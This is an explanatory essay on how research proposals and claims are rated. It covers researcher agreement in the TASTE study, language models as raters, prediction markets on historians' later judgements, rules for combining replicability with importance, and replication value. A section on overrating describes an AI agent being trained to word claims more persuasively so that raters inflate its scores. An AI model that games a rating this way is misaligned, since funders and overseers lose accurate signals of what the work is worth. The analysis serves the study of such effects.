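In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Ten researchers scored the overall quality of 135 proposals from 1 to 5, all written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

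Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, but only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident, which were fewer than one in five comparisons. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people who had not talked to each other, so the increase wasn't just people agreeing with their discussion partners out of politeness. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

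The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal before discussing it. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models tested later had the resources to form a considered opinion. The proposals may also have been unusually similar, since one model wrote them all. When a confident researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points, other researchers agreed about 80% of the time. So a panel can probably separate very good ideas from poor ones, but its ranking of the top proposals may be mostly noise.

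### Ratings from language models

Baig and colleagues turned 92 of the clearest comparisons into a test for language models. They estimate that an experienced researcher would get 77% right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and the other leading models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

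Other tests have produced similar results. *TastyBench* asked models to compare the core ideas of 38 papers on training language models, and checked their rankings against how quickly the papers gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave 14 newer models 502 choices from research and engineering, each between two options. It notes that many models change their answer when the options swap places, so it gave a model credit only if it chose correctly in both orders.

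Language models have done better with published articles. In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research assessment, panels grade articles from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, report that in most fields ChatGPT's scores, based only on titles and abstracts, correlate more strongly with REF quality than citation rates do. The comparison is rough because the REF destroyed the scores of individual articles, so researchers have to use department averages. REF quality also includes rigour, so a funder who combined it with predicted replicability would count reliability twice. A significance rating alone would be closer to research importance.

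Authors can influence such ratings by how they word their abstracts. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched about 99,000 REF articles for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5% of abstracts contained at least one, and ChatGPT scored these articles 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale, depending on the broad area of research. In 30 of 34 fields, the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

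This doesn't show that the phrases caused the higher scores, because authors of more novel work have more reason to use them. ChatGPT also ranked articles with the phrases higher than their departments' REF averages would suggest, but that could happen without bias, because an unusually original article deserves to rank above its department's average.

Experiments that changed only the wording give better evidence that wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which researchers repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using feedback from language models' review scores, and left the rest of each paper unchanged. Ratings from three models rose. In another, making the novelty claims in 120 conference submissions more assertive generally raised the scores, and making them more cautious generally lowered them. The effects varied between models, and most of this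 evidence comes from machine learning.

Models can also make new work sound less original than it is. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked models whether anyone had studied them. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary written answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. A funder who based novelty ratings on the written answers would underrate questions that the same model had judged unstudied. When the model was asked for a narrow judgement first and built its written answer from that, the share it plainly described as unstudied rose from 8% to 95%.

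A model's ratings may also reflect different values from an expert's. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward models trained on the two researchers' ratings predicted each other's preferences about 75% of the time. The one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was right 54% of the time for one researcher and 46% for the other.

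Gu and colleagues then trained idea generators on these rewards. To reduce the effect of persuasive wording, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, and ideas lost points for faults such as presenting expected results as established. The two researchers preferred the trained generators' ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out luck.

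### Betting on what historians will think

One could also forecast what better-informed judges will say later. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that academic institutions reward "being popular, rather than being right", and proposed that scientists bet on scientific questions. Hanson later extended the idea from truth to importance in blog posts.

In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, Hanson proposes choosing a small random sample of papers in, say, 30 years and having historians rank each against others of its time. The historians would consider how important the paper's topic was, how true and novel its claims were, and how influential it could have been with more attention. Traders today would buy contracts that pay more for a higher rank, so the price would forecast the historians' ranking. Another 30 years later, a second group of historians might review the rankings,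 to give the first group a reason to be careful. Because the ranking covers both truth and importance, a funder wouldn't need a separate rule to combine them.

*Shoulda-Listened Futures* explains how authors could pay for this. At a 3% real return, $10 invested per work grows to about $190 in a century. If historians evaluate one work in a hundred, they can spend about $19,000 on each evaluation. They would divide a fixed total of attention among the works, so they couldn't give them all top marks.

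A reader of that post doubted that historians would be impartial, because the winners of a dispute shape how later generations see it. For example, a loyalist who opposed American independence might get a less fair hearing today than in the 1700s. *Intellectual Prestige Futures* suggests a sensible first test: having several teams of historians independently rank work from past centuries. If the teams agreed no more often than the safety researchers did before their discussions, there would be little for a market to forecast.

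Traders would also have little reason to study most papers. Suppose a trader discovers that a contract priced at 40 cents is worth 60 cents, and buys 1,000 of them. The expected profit is $200 if historians are certain to evaluate the paper, but $2 if the chance of that is 1%. The organisers could multiply the payoffs by 100, as Replication Markets did on a smaller scale, but the trader would then have a small chance of a large payoff decades later.

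Rewarding authors based on the price would create another problem, because an author would have to impress only today's traders. *More Academic Prestige Futures* predicts that authors will buy contracts on their own work and that other traders will push the price back down. A reader replied that researchers would also learn which features raise prices and use questionable practices to make their studies look like highly priced ones.

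Institutions may not want the forecasts. Hanson recalls in *Conquest and Liberation of Academia* that every journal refused to say it would consider replication forecasts when choosing papers. A more practical version would forecast the verdict of an expert panel that meets in two or three years to judge a random sample of claims in depth.

### Three rules for combining the scores

Suppose a funder can reward one of three claims, each with a predicted replicability r and a rated importance V out of 10.

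| Claim | r | V | r × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.50 | 10 | 5.0 |

The funder could use a weighted sum, w × r + (1 − w) × V/10, where w is the weight on replicability. C ranks first if w is below 0.71, B if w is between 0.71 and 0.86, and A if w is higher. The formula gives the funder no basis for choosing w. A weighted sum also allows a high score on one measure to make up for a near-zero score on the other. With equal weights, a sensational claim with an r of 0.02 and a V of 10 scores 0.51, more than A's 0.45.

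Multiplying r by V avoids this, because a claim with almost no chance of replicating gets almost no credit. C scores highest under this rule. The product also rewards extra rigour more when the claim is more important. Raising r by 0.05 adds 0.5 to C's score but only 0.05 to A's.

The product treats a false claim as worthless, but false claims can do harm. In the model used earlier, C is 61% likely to be true and B is 94% likely. If the harm from a false claim, like the benefit from a true one, is proportional to its importance, B becomes the better choice when the harm is more than about two thirds of the benefit.

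A third rule sets a floor, such as an r of at least 0.7, and picks the most important claim above it, which is B. Authors gain nothing by choosing a claim safer than the floor requires, so the rule limits the pressure towards claims that everyone already believes. C is below the floor, but in the earlier model a second positive study would raise its r from 0.50 to 0.77, and C would then beat B. A floor therefore works better if authors can resubmit a claim with more evidence and the funder pays for the second study.

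All three rules require raters to judge how much a claim would change what people know, not how important its topic is. Otherwise "smoking causes lung cancer" could receive an r of 0.80 and a V of 10 and beat C under every rule, although nobody would learn anything from it.

### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Now add a fourth claim, D, with an r of 0.60. Raters give it 9 for importance, but it is really worth 2.

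| Rule | Winner among A, B and C | Winner after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.4 | C | C |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.6 | C | D |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.8 | B | B |
| Product | C | D |
| Floor of 0.7, then highest V | B | B |

D's product is 5.4, just ahead of C's 5.0, although it would be only 1.2 if the importance rating were accurate. The floor excludes D only because its r is too low. If D had an r of 0.72, it would pass the floor and beat B by 9 to 4. A floor on replicability therefore does not protect against a safe claim with an inflated importance rating.

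Even honest errors make the highest-rated claim look better than it is. Suppose true importance and raters' errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-rated of 100 claims will be rated 3.5 points above the mean, but only half of that is importance and the other half is error. Averaging the scores of four independent raters reduces the overrating from about 1.8 points to 0.6 and raises the top claim's true importance from 1.8 to 2.2. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the highest-rated claim is still the best choice.

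Inflated ratings are more harmful, because searching harder can lead to a worse choice. Suppose an agent generates 1,000 claims, of which 10 deserve a 10 and receive one, and persuasive wording earns a 10 for 3% of the other 990. About 40 claims then share the top rating, and only a quarter of them are important. If training makes the agent's wording more persuasive and that 3% rises to 30%, only about 3% of its top-rated claims will be important. Adding more raters doesn't help if the same wording fools them all.

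Inflating a rating may also be far easier than improving a study. In the earlier example of a long shot, a stricter significance threshold raised the chance of replication from 0.50 to 0.75 but required about 70% more participants. Under the product rule, persuading raters to give a claim 9 instead of 6 also raises the reward by 50%, and might require only a new abstract. Neutral rewriting should remove some of this advantage. A funder could also have a panel closely examine a random sample of the winners to estimate how inflated the original ratings were.

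### Paying for a change in belief

A funder could instead pay for how much a study changes what informed people think. Forecasters would estimate the probability of a claim before the study and again after seeing its result, and the funder would pay in proportion to the difference. The table applies this to the same kind of study as before, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. Changes are in percentage points.

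| Probability before the study | Change after a positive result | Change after a negative result | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | +52 | −7 | 12.3 |
| 50% | +44 | −33 | 37.5 |
| 90% | +9 | −25 | 13.5 |
| 98% | +2 | −7 | 2.9 |

A researcher would earn most by testing claims with roughly even odds, which are also the most informative to test. Negative results would earn money too, and confirming what everyone knew would earn very little. This agrees with Gross and Bergstrom's earlier argument for judging research after it is done, in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021).

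The main weakness is that a false result can change beliefs as much as a true one. A positive result for the 9% claim raises forecasters' estimate by 52 points, although 39% of such results are false. A researcher who fabricated such a result would collect more than four times the average payment for an honest study.

The funder could reduce this temptation by waiting until later work shows whether the claim is true, then paying for the improvement in the forecasts' Brier score. If the claim is true, moving the forecast from 9% to 61% improves the score by 0.68. If it is false, the same move worsens the score by 0.36, and the researcher would owe money or lose future funding. But this requires replicating, or otherwise reliably testing, at least a random sample of claims.

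Hanson's subsidised prediction markets already pay traders for moving a price towards its final value, so researchers could earn money by trading on their own results. A reader of *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* objected that bets on a future consensus would encourage researchers to keep data secret and publish false results. Someone replied that academics already have many incentives to do this, which is true but doesn't justify adding another.

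Authors could also try to lower the first forecast, for example by describing a promising plan unconvincingly. Like information gain, a change in belief doesn't measure importance, so a funder would have to multiply it by an importance rating, which authors could inflate as before.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, tested a related way to reward research agents. They measured whether an agent's explanation of a planned experiment helped a language model forecast the result. The model saw a description of the experiment alone, with the agent's explanation, or with an explanation written for a different case. An explanation earns credit if it makes the forecasts more accurate.

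Across 336 cases, Ning and colleagues could not confirm that the explanations made forecasts more accurate. In the 72 cases on predicting chemical toxicity, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the right explanation and 0.0202 with the wrong one. Yet the right explanation reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, and the wrong one by 59.1%. An explanation that researchers had written about a known mechanism did reduce the error, so the test could detect a useful explanation.

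These experiments concern explanations of planned changes to machine-learning models, not payments to scientists. Still, they suggest that a funder should base payment on whether forecasts become more accurate, not on whether they change or agree more closely, since text with no useful information can have those effects.

### Letting importance decide what to replicate

Importance ratings may do less damage if they determine which claims get tested instead of what authors earn. Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, propose a formula for choosing:

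replication value = value × uncertainty

Value is how much depends on being right about the claim, and uncertainty is the probability that current opinion about it is wrong. The formula gives about 3.9 for claim C, 2.3 for D, 0.3 for B and 0 for A, using the probabilities of truth implied by the earlier model. The funder would therefore test C first, whereas a reward for predicted replicability would discourage C more than any of the other claims.

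This resembles the policy of replicating whatever attracts interest, which saved effort in the simulation by Lewandowsky and Oberauer, but it also accounts for how doubtful each claim is. It gives authors less reason to exaggerate the importance of doubtful claims, because a higher rating makes a test more likely. But it doesn't solve the problem with D. Replicating D would show whether it is true, but not that its importance is 2 rather than 9, so D could replicate successfully and keep its inflated rating. If a failed replication hurt authors more than a successful one helped them, they might also try to make their work look unimportant. A funder could prevent this by substantially rewarding important claims that replicate.

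Isager and colleagues make the formula easy to use by estimating value from a paper's citations per year and uncertainty from its sample size, with smaller samples counting as more uncertain. Their reply to critics compares two studies from 2015, one with 33 participants and 303 citations and the other with 213 participants and 123 citations. If uncertainty falls with the square root of sample size, as a standard error does, the first study's replication value is about six times the second's.

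Ranking the studies by the strength of their evidence would reverse that order. The first study had a p-value below .001, while the second had one of .048, which is barely significant. Isager and colleagues reply that strong evidence that an effect exists can leave its size very uncertain when the sample is small. That is a fair defence if the size matters, but someone who only wanted to know whether the effects were real should replicate the second study first.

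Critics have objected to both parts of the estimate. Bekkers, in *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, would replace citations and sample size with how much a claim affects society, how severely the original study tested it, and how much a replication would add. Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij, in *Thinking beyond RVCN*, argue that relying on two numbers oversimplifies a complicated decision. Other commentators point out that prestige attracts citations and that authors can buy them.

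Isager and colleagues accept many of these limits and say nobody should rely on the formula without further validation. They recommend using it only to shortlist candidates, which researchers would then inspect closely. That inspection could catch bought citations. In their early data, studies that researchers had already chosen to replicate tend to have high replication values. This suggests that the formula matches replicators' existing preferences, but it doesn't show that those replications were the most useful ones.

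Feldman (2025), in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, worries that the formula will discourage replication. Only about 0.2% of psychology publications are replications, so almost any new one is worth having, and replicators also find errors, improve measures and revive neglected work. Feldman reports that reviewers had already applied the replication value criteria to finished replications that Feldman's team submitted for publication. Isager and colleagues agree that a low score shouldn't disqualify a replication, but also suggest that a journal could promise to publish replications of any of its own papers that score above a threshold. Replicators would then have a reason to choose highly cited papers with small samples, even if other claims needed testing more.
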